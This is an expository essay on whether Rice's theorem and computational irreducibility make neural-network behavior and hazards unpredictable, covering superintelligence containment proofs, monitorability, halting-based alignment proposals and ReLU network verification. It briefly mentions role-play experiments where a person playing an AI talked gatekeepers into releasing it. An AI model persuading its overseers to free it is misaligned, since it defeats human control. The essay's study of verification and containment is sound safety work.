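# Computational irreducibility and Rice's theorem as arguments against predicting what a neural network will learn

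## The claim that learned behavior cannot be predicted

A neural network gets most of its behavior from numbers that an automatic procedure adjusts, and only a little from rules that a programmer writes. Builders and regulators would therefore like to know beforehand what a given design will learn from given data. Some writers on AI safety hold that this can never be known, citing two ideas from the theory of computation. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is the result that no single procedure can decide what arbitrary programs do. The second idea is computational irreducibility, Stephen Wolfram's term for processes whose outcome nobody can learn with substantially less work than running them.

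### How training makes a network

People design the architecture, which specifies how many layers the network has, what connects to what, and which operations each layer performs. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The results feed the next layer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image model whose first layers come to detect edges and whose deeper layers combine such features into faces. The edge detectors develop during training without anyone programming them.

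Training usually starts from random weights. The software feeds in examples, measures how wrong the outputs are (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Write $w_t$ for all the weights after $t$ updates, $L_t$ for the loss on the examples used at that step, and $\eta$ for a small step size. Then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L_t(w_t),$$

where the gradient $\nabla L_t$ lists how steeply the loss changes with each weight. A training run is this one line, repeated until the developer stops it.

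The simplest case is a network with a single weight $w$ that outputs $wx$, trained on one example, input 2 with correct answer 6. The loss is $(2w-6)^2$. Starting from $w=1$ with step size 0.1, gradient descent gives 2.6, then 2.92, then 2.984, approaching 3. Algebra shows that the weight after $t$ updates is $w_t = 3 - 2(0.2)^t$, which gives the weight after a thousand updates without running any of them. The dispute is about whether a similar formula exists for the networks people care about, or whether a cruder prediction would be enough.

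According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training, the first stage of training a large model, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller dataset. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that mathematics and code completely specify a network and its training, at least in principle. Predicting what the network will learn is still difficult because it has millions to trillions of weights, its functions are deeply nested, and its loss has no single, simple valley.

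An architecture and a dataset do not determine a single network, because the result also depends on the random starting weights and the random order of the examples. A developer who fixes both, along with the way the chips round numbers, can get the same network again by repeating the training, but this does not predict what the network will learn before it is trained.

### Programs and undecidable questions

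Theorists model programs as Turing machines, which are idealized computers with unlimited memory and time. A yes-or-no question about programs is decidable if a single procedure always stops with the right answer, whatever the program. Whether a machine has at most 100 states is decidable, because a procedure can count them. Whether a program stops within a thousand steps is also decidable, because a procedure can run the program for that many steps and check.

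Without the thousand-step limit, the question becomes the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be undecidable in 1936. If a checker always answered correctly, a programmer could write a program that gives the checker its own code, then loops forever if the answer is "it stops" and stops if the answer is "it runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so the checker cannot exist. Rice's theorem extends this result to every semantic property that some programs have and others lack. A semantic property concerns what a program computes, not how it is written.

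A question can be undecidable for programs in general and still be answerable for a particular program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then halts, which anyone can predict.

Irreducibility is a different obstacle from Rice's theorem, though people often conflate them. Rice's theorem concerns whether one procedure can work for all programs, however long it takes, while irreducibility concerns how much computation it takes to predict a single process. A training run of a million updates is sure to stop, so the halting question about it is trivial. But if the run is irreducible, nobody can find out where it ends up with much less computation than the million updates require.

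### The argument in premises

Assembled from the writers who defend parts of it, the argument runs as follows.

1. A trained network is a program, and so is the training run that produces it.
2. What programs do is undecidable, by Rice's theorem, or else computationally irreducible, so that no method beats running them.
3. Therefore people can learn a network's behavior only by training it and then testing it.
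4. Therefore nobody can analyze its hazards beforehand.

The argument is right that networks and training runs are programs. Most of its problems come from two inferences. The first goes from what is true of programs in general to a conclusion about one particular program. The second goes from not knowing everything a network will do to not knowing whether it can do a specified harmful thing.

Rice's theorem is also a poor basis for claiming that running a network is the *only* way to know what it does. If the theorem barred people from knowing what a network does, testing would be no more help than analysis. Watching a program that has not stopped yet does not reveal whether it ever will, and a thousand good answers do not establish a property of all answers. Computational irreducibility fits the claim much better.

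### Who makes the claim

The main statement of this claim comes from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. His *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) defines unpredictability as the "inability to precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" an intelligent system will take in pursuit of its objectives, even for someone who knows its final goals. Yampolskiy describes computational irreducibility and Rice's theorem as well-known impossibility results strongly related to the subject, but his proof uses neither. It supposes that a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

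The proof is only a few lines long and treats predicting a decision as the same ability as making it. But a person with the system's code, enough paper and a few million years could work out each decision exactly by hand without becoming any smarter. This is arguably far too slow to count as prediction, but the argument then depends on the claim that no faster method exists, and the proof gives no argument for that claim. It also doesn't cover architectures, data or training.

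A later survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy, *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), separates two results that the argument combines. It sorts dozens of impossibility theorems by the kind of obstacle involved, placing Rice's theorem under deduction (the limits on reaching certainty by proof) and the unpredictability of superhuman AI under induction (the limits on inferring a model from finite experience). Its table marks the unpredictability proof as not rigorous, with a query about the definition of "superhuman".

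The definition also excludes less than the title suggests. Yampolskiy grants that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible. For example, the developers of the chess program Deep Blue did not know what moves it would make, but they could predict that it would try to win. The paper concludes that perfectly safe AI is impossible but that safer AI is still worth working for, because people can make *some* predictions about the systems they design. The journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* has the more exact subtitle "On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent", which limits the claim to predicting every action. Yampolskiy repeated the definition and the proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

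Irreducibility is prominent in *On monitorability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2024), which argues that nobody can reliably foresee some capabilities of advanced systems before they appear. Such systems may be too complex for simplified models, it argues, so any monitor built on a simplification could miss something important. The paper presents this as a possibility and does not show that any network or training run is irreducible. It also accepts that fitted trends can forecast general gains in capability. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) summarizes Wolfram as arguing that forcing machine learning to be understandable would cut it off from the power of irreducible processes.

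Other writers build on undecidability. In the best-known case, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that no procedure can guarantee that a superintelligent machine able to run arbitrary programs will do no harm. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) goes furthest, arguing in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the conflict between generality and certified safety is structural and that better engineering cannot remove it. That result concerns Turing-complete systems, which can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. Gumbau Mezquita allows that the safety question is decidable for a single fixed, finite system, though deciding it may take an infeasible amount of computation. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) states explicitly that Rice's theorem applies where the governed programs are Turing-complete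 and the rule concerns their behavior. Its example is an agent with free use of a general-purpose programming language, rather than a network's weights.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites several undecidability and hardness results against general guarantees of good behavior, but concedes that these are worst-case results and that particular restricted systems may be easy to verify. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* considers the same objection, using a calculator as its example. No procedure can tell, for every possible system, whether it will behave like a calculator, yet people build reliable calculators. The essay responds by shifting the burden of proof to developers who want to guarantee safety, who would have to show at least that their system never ends up running arbitrary programs. This is a reasonable requirement, but it does not show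 that such a guarantee is impossible.

*AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without naming computational irreducibility or Rice's theorem. It argues that a theory of a trained network would be a catalogue of billions of weights, and that the only way to predict from it is to simulate the network on the exact input in question. Worden compares the network to a program that multiplies integers by looking them up in a vast table of unknown origin. In this example, the program passes 120 tests, but the results give no reason to trust the next case because no theory connects one entry with another.

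The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't support Worden's conclusion that no deduction can establish *any* general property of a network across a set of inputs. A second computer can check a finite table line by line, so the example shows that checking takes a lot of computation and that there is no compact theory to replace it. Großmann's list of hardness results also counts against so strong a conclusion, since it includes a common type of network whose simple properties can always be checked, although doing so takes a great deal of computation in the worst case.

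### What developers report

Developers also describe learned behavior as surprising, but on quite different grounds. The abstract of Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes an unusual combination of predictable loss over a broad range of text and unpredictable specific capabilities, inputs and outputs. Anthropic's policy memo on the same research links the predictable part to the resources used in training. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Ganguli and colleagues, who did the research, add that a capability may stay unknown even after training, until somebody happens to supply the input that brings it out.

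Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* relays an account by Dario Amodei, who worked on the language model GPT-3 at OpenAI. During training, OpenAI found that the model could speak Italian and write Python, and had expected neither. After the model's release, OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that it could also build websites in JavaScript. The Decoder quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calling the technology "more akin to something grown than something made". Bengio and colleagues' report, which had an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, says in its executive summary that capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and lists this among the technical obstacles to managing risk.

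These statements rest on experience, not on Rice's theorem or computational irreducibility. They therefore show better than those arguments how forecasting has gone so far, but they are not evidence that it must continue that way. OpenAI's researchers were surprised that the model learned JavaScript because they weren't expecting it, not because they had a method for predicting it that failed for reasons of principle.

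### Two starting points and three targets

"Predict" refers to several different tasks in these arguments, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between them. Specifying what information the forecaster has and what the forecaster wants to know helps avoid this.

| In hand | Exact outputs | Averages | Hazard class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | What will this network output on each input it may meet? | How often will it err on inputs of a known kind? | Can any permitted input lead to an output in a specified harmful set? |
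| Only architecture and data | What will the network that training produces output on each input? | What average error will training reach? | Can training on these data produce a network with such outputs? |

Once a network is trained, its function is fixed. Computing the output for one input takes one pass through the layers, and the difficulty comes from the number of possible inputs. Someone who has only the architecture and the data must also predict the training run, including the effect of random draws not yet made. People confuse these two problems partly because they use the word "emergence" for both. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research center, distinguishes between properties that are hard to read off a network's individual parameters and capabilities that appear suddenly as developers scale models up, and only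 the first meaning presupposes a trained network.

A system's average behavior can be easy to predict even when predicting its exact outputs is hopeless. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) uses the air in a room to make this point against Wolfram. Nobody can follow the molecules, yet pressure, volume and temperature obey $pV = nRT$. But a good average may hide a disastrous failure. A network that errs once in ten thousand requests has an excellent average, but at ten million requests a day it fails a thousand times, and the average does not show whether any of those failures is harmful.

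A hazard class, meaning a specified set of harmful behaviors, is another distinct target of prediction, and sometimes an easier one than exact outputs. Suppose a network controls a drug pump and its last operation squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 10 milliliters. Someone who cannot predict a single dose still knows from the architecture alone, before any training, that the network will never output a dose above 10 milliliters. This limit does not rule out every harmful dose, since 9 milliliters may kill a patient who needed 2, and a hazard such as "helps a user build a weapon" has no comparable numerical boundary. It is unclear how far the pump example generalizes, but it shows that failing to predict exact outputs does not by itself mean failing to rule out a hazard.

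Yampolskiy's definition belongs in the column for exact outputs. Anthropic's predictable loss belongs under averages, in the row for architecture and data. The surprises Amodei described belong in the same row, but they are failures to predict particular skills. Gumbau Mezquita and *The Two Boundaries* do address hazard classes, but for every program in a very broad family at once. The conclusion that nobody can analyze hazards beforehand concerns one particular architecture and dataset, the bottom right-hand cell, and neither the definition nor the theorems directly address that case.

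## Proofs about arbitrary programs: Rice's theorem and its use against AI safety checks

Whether Rice's theorem rules out a particular safety check depends on the theorem's exact wording, which the AI literature often shortens. The theorem is about the functions that programs compute. A program $M$ computes a function $\varphi_M$, which maps each input to the output $M$ gives when it stops and is undefined for inputs on which $M$ runs forever. A property $P$ is any set of such functions, for example those that never output a number above 10. It is non-trivial if $P$ contains at least one computable function and excludes at least one.

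For a non-trivial property $P$, there is no program $C$ that stops on every program $M$ with the output

$$C(M) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \varphi_M \in P, \\ 0 & \text{if } \varphi_M \notin P. \end{cases}$$

*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) deals with sets whose members a program can list, and uses "complete recursiveness" for what later authors call decidability. Since $P$ is a set of functions, two programs that compute the same function either both have the property or both lack it. The theorem therefore does not directly apply to running time, memory use or code length.

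### The proof

A checker for $P$ would also solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Gumbau Mezquita gives the standard argument in an appendix. Let $f_\varnothing$ be the function that is undefined on every input, and suppose it lacks $P$. Since $P$ is non-trivial, some program $Q$ computes a function that has $P$.

1. Take any program $M$ and any input $w$. The aim is to find out whether $M$ halts on $w$.
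2. Write a program $N$ that, on any input $y$, first runs $M$ on $w$. If that run stops, $N$ discards the result, runs $Q$ on $y$ and returns the output of $Q$.
3. If $M$ halts on $w$, then $N$ behaves like $Q$ on every $y$, so $\varphi_N = \varphi_Q$ and $N$ has $P$. If $M$ does not halt on $w$, then $N$ never reaches $Q$, so $\varphi_N = f_\varnothing$ and $N$ lacks $P$.
4. Give the code of $N$ to $C$. The output is 1 exactly when $M$ halts on $w$.

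The proof doesn't require running $N$. $N$ takes only a few lines to write, however long $M$ would run, and $C$ needs only those lines as input. If $f_\varnothing$ has $P$ instead, we choose a $Q$ that lacks $P$, and the two answers swap.

Safety usually belongs to this swapped case, because a program that never outputs anything never outputs anything harmful. CSER gives a version in three lines of code:

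```
def program(input):
    program2(input)
    unsafe_function()
```

If `program2` is itself harmless, the whole program is unsafe exactly when `program2` halts. Suppose `program2` goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The three lines are then safe exactly when no such number exists, that is, when Goldbach's conjecture from 1742 is true. A checker that worked on all programs would have to settle this conjecture, and every other conjecture of the same form, just by reading the code.

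### What the theorem requires

The theorem rules out a single checker that works for all programs and all inputs and never answers "unknown". Dropping some of these requirements helps a great deal, but dropping others helps only if another requirement is dropped too.

Suppose people may use a different argument for each program. Any one program is either safe or unsafe, so a checker that just prints the right word is correct for that program. This doesn't help anyone find the right word, but it means no individual program can be "undecidable". CSER compares the situation with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

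However, some individual programs are safe even though a given formal system cannot prove it. Gumbau Mezquita cites Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot prove some truths, including its own consistency. A program could search for a contradiction in such a system's axioms and do something harmful if it found one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is safe, but the system cannot prove that it is.

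No checker can decide safety even for programs that always stop, if their inputs can be arbitrarily long. The proof above depends on a program that may not stop, but it can be adapted. On input $y$, the new program runs $M$ on $w$ for only as many steps as $y$ has characters, then gives a harmful output if $M$ has stopped and a harmless one otherwise. This program always stops, and fairly quickly, but it is safe on every input exactly if $M$ never halts on $w$, so a checker for such programs would solve the halting problem. If the inputs also have a fixed length of $L$ bits, there are only $2^L$ of them, and a checker can try them all.

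Restricting the check to a single input does not by itself make it easier. The program $N$ in the proof ignores its input until $M$ has stopped, so deciding what $N$ does on input 0 is as hard as the halting problem.

Allowing a checker to answer "unknown" brings the largest practical gain. A checker that is never wrong must leave infinitely many programs undecided. If it left only finitely many, a programmer could add the missing answers in a table and get the complete checker that Rice's theorem rules out. But the theorem does not determine which programs are left undecided, and they need not include any that people want to use. Engineers rely on checkers of this kind, which pass only what they can prove safe. Another kind of checker runs a program on more and more inputs for more and more steps. It will eventually catch any harmful output, but it can never confirm that a program is safe.

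### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues called strict containment "infeasible" in their 2016 abstract and "impossible" in the 2021 journal version. In their model, a superintelligent machine runs a program $R$ on an input $D$, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the output $R(D)$. A function Harm$(R,D)$ decides whether running $R$ on $D$ would harm people, and a function Control$(R,D)$ allows the run if and only if it would not.

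Alfonseca and colleagues then define a program HaltHarm$(T,I)$, which runs a Turing machine $T$ on input $I$ and then carries out a harmful action, HarmHumans. A Turing machine is isolated from the world, so the first step cannot hurt anyone. HaltHarm therefore does harm if and only if $T$ halts on $I$, and a working Harm function would solve the halting problem. The proof uses the same construction as the earlier three-line program, and it correctly shows that no Harm function can work for all pairs $(R,D)$.

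Its practical meaning depends on the words "if and only if", which require containment to stop every harmful run *and* allow every harmless one. Never switching the machine on would hurt nobody, but it would not count as containment because it would stop the harmless runs too. A control that blocks every program it cannot show to be harmless need not let any harmful program through, and its only errors would then be harmless programs that it blocks. It therefore does not follow, as Alfonseca and colleagues conclude, that people must at best accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when judging whether a machine is harmful. They also infer that a Harm function would have to simulate $R(D)$, but a checker can reason about code without running it, as in the earlier example of the pump whose last operation limits every dose to 10 milliliters.

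In its press announcement, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, the Max Planck Society left out most of the paper's qualifications. It did explain that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world, which is a much narrower claim than the title. CSER wrote a response because many popular summaries presented the paper as proof that complex AI without unintended consequences is impossible. CSER replied that developers study particular programs, that engineers reason successfully about what their software will do, and that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, has even been used to show that an operating system was implemented correctly.

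This is right about Rice's theorem but less reassuring about neural networks. People can prove properties of an operating system partly because they wrote each part for a reason and can turn those reasons into steps of a proof. CSER recommends writing code so that it is easier to verify. In a trained network, people write the architecture but not the weights, so this advice applies easily to a hazard that the architecture limits and much less easily to one that depends on what the weights have come to encode.

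Alfonseca and colleagues also mention formal verification, but dismiss it for superintelligence because it works only on highly restricted classes of programs and inputs. They argue that superintelligent machines would use Turing-complete programming languages and take the state of the world as input. However, a program written in a Turing-complete language can't necessarily do everything the language allows. For example, CSER's one-line program only prints a message and stops.

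The paper also compares containment with the busy beaver problem. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that leaves the most symbols on an initially blank tape before halting, among all machines with the same number of states. In 2021 busy beavers were known only for machines with fewer than five states. The best five-state machine then known leaves 4,098 symbols after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other five-state machines were unresolved. The paper suggests that judging a superintelligence must be harder than this. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, produced a computer-checked proof that the 4,098-symbol machine is the five-state busy beaver.

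The comparison supports both sides. The general problem is undecidable, but as Alfonseca and colleagues themselves explain, people can solve it for any given number of states, using algorithms whose complexity must grow without limit as that number rises. On the other hand, CSER claims that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. The five-state machines did turn out to be predictable, but some of them took decades to settle, though nobody had designed them to be difficult.

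### Properties of how a machine works

Alfonseca and colleagues add that people may not even know when a superintelligence has arrived, because by Rice's theorem "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine is undecidable. As worded, this is false, because some non-trivial properties, such as the number of states, are decidable. Fox (2024) bases a critique on this error in wording in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. Fox calls any set of machines a trait, and Rice's theorem covers only semantic traits.

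According to Fox, intelligence is probably not semantic. People would have been less inclined to call ChatGPT intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each query, even if the answers had been the same. Rice's theorem does not cover traits that include a time limit, because adding idle loops can make a program miss the limit without changing the function it computes. Fox makes a similar argument about containment. A machine that writes a secret on its tape and then erases it may leak the secret to anyone watching, even though a machine that never wrote it would produce the same output.

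Fox is right that Rice's theorem does not settle these cases, and notes that a trait can fall outside the theorem and still be undecidable. This second point matters more for safety checks. One example is the trait "answers within a time limit that grows with the length of the input, and never gives a harmful output". The program described earlier, which runs $M$ for as many steps as its input has characters, meets any reasonably generous limit of this kind. It therefore has the trait exactly if $M$ never halts on $w$, so the trait is undecidable. A fixed limit would change this, because a machine that must stop within 1,000 steps can read at most 1,000 symbols of any input, which leaves finitely many cases.

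Fox expects containment to be undecidable anyway, partly because of five role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played an AI trying to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. Yudkowsky succeeded three times. The results are some evidence that people are poor gatekeepers, but they don't bear on whether a procedure for checking machines exists.

### Machines that always halt

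Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept the theorem and draw a more constructive conclusion in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They expanded this conclusion in the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They assume that a judge already exists, a function $J(i,o)$ that returns "true" if output $o$ is acceptable for input $i$. They then ask whether a verifier can tell, for any given AI model, whether the judge would approve its output on every input.

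They prove informally that it can't by adapting the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. A model that contains the verifier's code could run it on itself and then act contrary to the verdict. Restricting the models can prevent this contradiction. For example, a model with a strict time limit cannot finish running a verifier that needs more time than the limit allows.

Melo and colleagues propose building only from a finite set of models and operations, where the models provably have the desired property and the operations provably preserve it. Their main example is an ordinary feed-forward network, which always halts because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers. With inputs of $L$ bits, a checker could submit all $2^L$ input-output pairs to the judge. They call this decidable but intractable. Even for grayscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, at 8 bits per pixel, there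 are about $10^{1888}$ possible inputs.

Running the judge while the system is in use takes less work. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a fixed output that the judge accepts. This guarantees that the judge accepts the final output of any model that halts, whatever its weights. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and according to the paper, the main practical difficulty is defining one. The paper compares its judge with Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained to block harmful outputs from language models. These filters do the same job but learn it from data, so they lack the guarantee.

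The proposal's worked example of building from proven parts shows that halting, but not harmlessness, carries over from single layers to whole networks. A pump controller that never gives more than 10 milliliters at a time can still do harm by giving 10 milliliters every minute. Melo and colleagues recognize a version of this problem when they discuss loops. A language model normally stops when it produces an end marker, but it may never produce one, so developers cap the number of steps. An agent that calls the model repeatedly adds another loop that the cap does not limit, and a judge that evaluates only single outputs does not evaluate the sequence.

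They suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. To keep verification manageable, they would aim for something like $2^{80}$ possible states instead of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, with about 32 final states that specialists could examine by hand. A counter of this sort really does force the system to stop. The journal version also offers a softer method, which is to give the system a utility function

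$$U(t,s) = R(s) - \alpha e^{\beta t},$$

where $R(s)$ is the reward for reaching state $s$, $t$ is the time in operation, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. The penalty eventually outweighs any bounded reward, and the paper describes this as "mathematically guaranteeing eventual halting". But it guarantees halting only for a system that in fact maximizes $U$. The paper itself opens with the problem that a trained model may pursue a different objective from the one its developers specified, so the penalty assumes a solution to the problem it is supposed to help with.

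Melo and colleagues also claim that once halting is decidable, other non-trivial properties are too. This is true of their networks, which take inputs of fixed size, but not of halting programs in general, as the example with inputs of unlimited length shows. They claim only that halting makes it possible to decide whether a system is safe, not that it makes the system safe.

### Finite hardware and self-modification

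In a direct reply to this proposal, Gumbau Mezquita grants that a single fixed, finite system is decidable by exhaustive search, but argues that a general AI needs a guarantee covering every finite configuration it might turn into. The obstacle cited is a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950, which shows that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary sentence of first-order logic is true in every finite structure. Such sentences combine relations between objects with "for all" and "there exists".

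The proof represents a Turing machine's computation as a grid, with one row for each time step and one column for each cell of the tape. If the machine halts, the grid is finite. A single logical sentence can require that the top row holds the starting configuration, that each later row follows from the one above by the machine's rules, and that some row contains the halting state. A finite grid satisfies this sentence if and only if the machine halts, so a procedure that could tell whether the sentence's negation holds in every finite structure would solve the halting problem.

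The theorem is sound, but it applies only if the structures can be arbitrarily large. A computer with $B$ bits of memory has at most $2^B$ states, and a data center of fixed size has finitely many possible configurations. If a developer can guarantee a limit on the system's memory, the problem is decidable. Gumbau Mezquita's objection is then that checking even one finite environment can be intractable.

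Gumbau Mezquita uses this to argue for what the paper calls a trilemma, in which no verifier for sufficiently expressive systems can be sound, complete and tractable. A verifier is sound if it never passes an unsafe system, complete if it passes every safe one, and tractable if its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For finite environments, Gumbau Mezquita argues that the hardest cases are PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and assumes that some of those problems can't be solved in polynomial time. Gumbau Mezquita also claims that some specifications have no sub-exponential procedure, but the assumption doesn't support this, because a procedure can be slower than polynomial and still be sub-exponential.

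The trilemma permits a verifier that is sound and fast but rejects some safe systems. One of the paper's examples is proof-carrying code, where the AI has to attach a proof of safety to each action before taking it. Checking a proof is quick, but the AI cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long. This limitation may be acceptable when the goal is to rule out a hazard.

Gumbau Mezquita's argument about self-modification is more original. It represents one step of self-modification as a rule $\Phi$ that turns a program's code into its successor's. Under certain conditions on $\Phi$, keeping the same safety status is itself a non-trivial semantic property, so by Rice's theorem no procedure can decide for every program whether its status will stay the same. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if people know a system is safe now, no algorithm can determine whether it will be safe after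 the next step.

The conclusion does not follow, and the paper's own example is a counterexample. In it, the property is "gives an answer on every input", and the rule keeps a program's answer to input 0 and deletes all the others. A program that has the property before the step always loses it, so anyone who knows the program has it can predict the result without calculation. The undecidable question is whether the program had the property to begin with, and the answer to that is already given in the conclusion.

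The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose that output 1 is harmful and that each modification changes every output of 2 into a 1. A program that never outputs 1 will then stay safe if and only if it never outputs 2, and by the construction in Rice's proof, no algorithm can decide this for all such programs. If a rule may instead rewrite everything except a final operation that limits the output to a safe range, the program always stays safe. Whether a safety certificate still holds after self-modification therefore depends on what the system may modify. In discussing containment, Gumbau Mezquita grants that the theorem may not apply if a system can choose only from a small, fixed set of modifications. Another option is to halt the system after each change and check it again before it resumes, which takes time but leaves a fixed system to check, as a network already is if its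 weights don't change during use.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that for any verifier that observes a system's behavior on finitely many inputs, there is a system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone. Gumbau Mezquita extends it to all verifiers, arguing that none can inspect infinitely many inputs, but a proof from the code doesn't have to inspect any. The limit on the pump's dose, for example, covers every input, including untested ones.

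The paper makes a similar argument against using one AI to supervise another. A supervisor that had to verify everything a general AI does would need to be equally general, and would then need a supervisor of its own. But a filter that rejects doses above 10 milliliters does not need to be that general.

### Must a general AI be able to run any program?

Alfonseca and colleagues answer the objection that developers care only about particular systems. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program it receives as input. The inputs then provide the variety that Rice's theorem requires. Even when $R$ is fixed, the input $D$ may contain any program, so no procedure can decide for every $D$ whether $R(D)$ does harm. This step is valid, and the distinction between particular and arbitrary programs is not enough to answer it.

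However, the assumption makes it easy to judge whether the machine as a whole is safe. Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that the language of $R$ contains the operation HarmHumans. A machine that has this operation and runs whatever it receives is unsafe, because somebody can give it a one-line program that calls the operation. Only classifying each input as safe or harmful is undecidable. Someone who had built such a machine would do better to remove the operation than to look for a perfect way to classify inputs.

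CSER questions the assumption that an AI would execute arbitrary programs. It argues that developers could build one that doesn't, and that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine, and CSER replies that people choose what to compute for reasons. This reply is fair for a system that chooses its own computations, but weaker for an agent that runs code supplied by users or web pages, because the agent's reasons no longer limit what runs.

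Such an agent's actions can be limited even if its computations are not. If the pump controller contains a universal computer but keeps the final operation that limits the dose, the computer can run any program, and no algorithm can decide in general whether it will ever produce a dose, but no dose will exceed 10 milliliters. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because every program that ends in this operation keeps doses within the limit, so the question is trivial for this class of programs.

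A time limit on each supplied program also restores decidability, because an operator can run the program up to the limit with its outputs disconnected. This test doesn't show how people and machines outside would react to the outputs, and if an output is itself a program that someone will run without a limit, the original problem returns. The argument from generality therefore holds for a system that has to run unrestricted programs, keeps its access to harmful operations, and must have every input sorted correctly, but it does not show that nobody can rule out any hazard in a general system. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a 2026 article in *PNAS Nexus*, goes further and infers from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that sufficiently powerful AI models will show irreducible and unpredictable behavior. But even if some questions about a system are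 undecidable, many of its properties may still be easy to prove.

None of these proofs rules out a computable answer to a hazard question about a particular architecture and dataset. Suppose the number of updates, the arithmetic of the chips and the random starting numbers are fixed, and the finished network always halts and takes inputs of limited length. A procedure can then carry out the training, try every permitted input, and report whether any output falls in the hazard class. If the random numbers come from an unknown 64-bit seed, the procedure can repeat this for each of the $2^{64}$ seeds. It always stops with the right answer, so the question is decidable. But the procedure is useless as a forecast, because it has to train the network before answering, and trying every input would then take impractically long.

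## Proofs about neural networks: what can be decided and at what cost

Rice's theorem does not apply to a finished feedforward network because, as Melo and colleagues note, such a network always halts and a checker can try all $2^L$ inputs of $L$ bits. This procedure is always correct, but it is practical only when $L$ is small. A pump controller that reads three 16-bit sensors has $2^{48}$ possible inputs, about 280 trillion, and a computer that evaluates a billion of them per second finishes in a little over three days. With five 32-bit readings, the same computer would need more than $10^{31}$ years.

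### The reachability problem

Researchers usually state the hazard question as a reachability problem. One set of linear inequalities defines the permitted inputs to a network $N$, and another defines a region of outputs. The problem is to decide whether some permitted input $x$ has an output $N(x)$ in that region. For the pump, the permitted inputs might be all readings from patients under 20 kilograms, and the region all doses above 5 milliliters. The final operation limits every dose to 10 milliliters, but whether a dose can exceed 5 milliliters for these patients depends on the weights.

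The standard definition treats inputs as real numbers, so there are infinitely many and a checker can't try them all. But on any given input, each ReLU (rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$) is either active, passing its sum on unchanged, or inactive, giving zero. The checker can therefore go through the finitely many patterns of active and inactive ReLUs instead. Within one pattern, the whole network is a linear function, so linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether any input fits the pattern and reaches the region.

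A tiny controller takes one reading $x$ between 0 and 5 and outputs a dose of $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-4)$ milliliters. Can the dose ever reach 7 milliliters?

| $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-3)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4)$ | Readings with this pattern | Dose | Largest dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 to 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Active | Inactive | 1.5 to 4 | $2x-3$ | 5 |
| Active | Active | 4 to 5 | $x+1$ | 6 |
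| Inactive | Active | None | – | – |

It cannot, and checking four cases proved this for infinitely many readings. But $k$ ReLUs can have up to $2^k$ activation patterns, which is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 ReLUs.

Is there a method that avoids going through the patterns? In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, who built an early verifier called Reluplex, argued that reachability is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for it would also yield one for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

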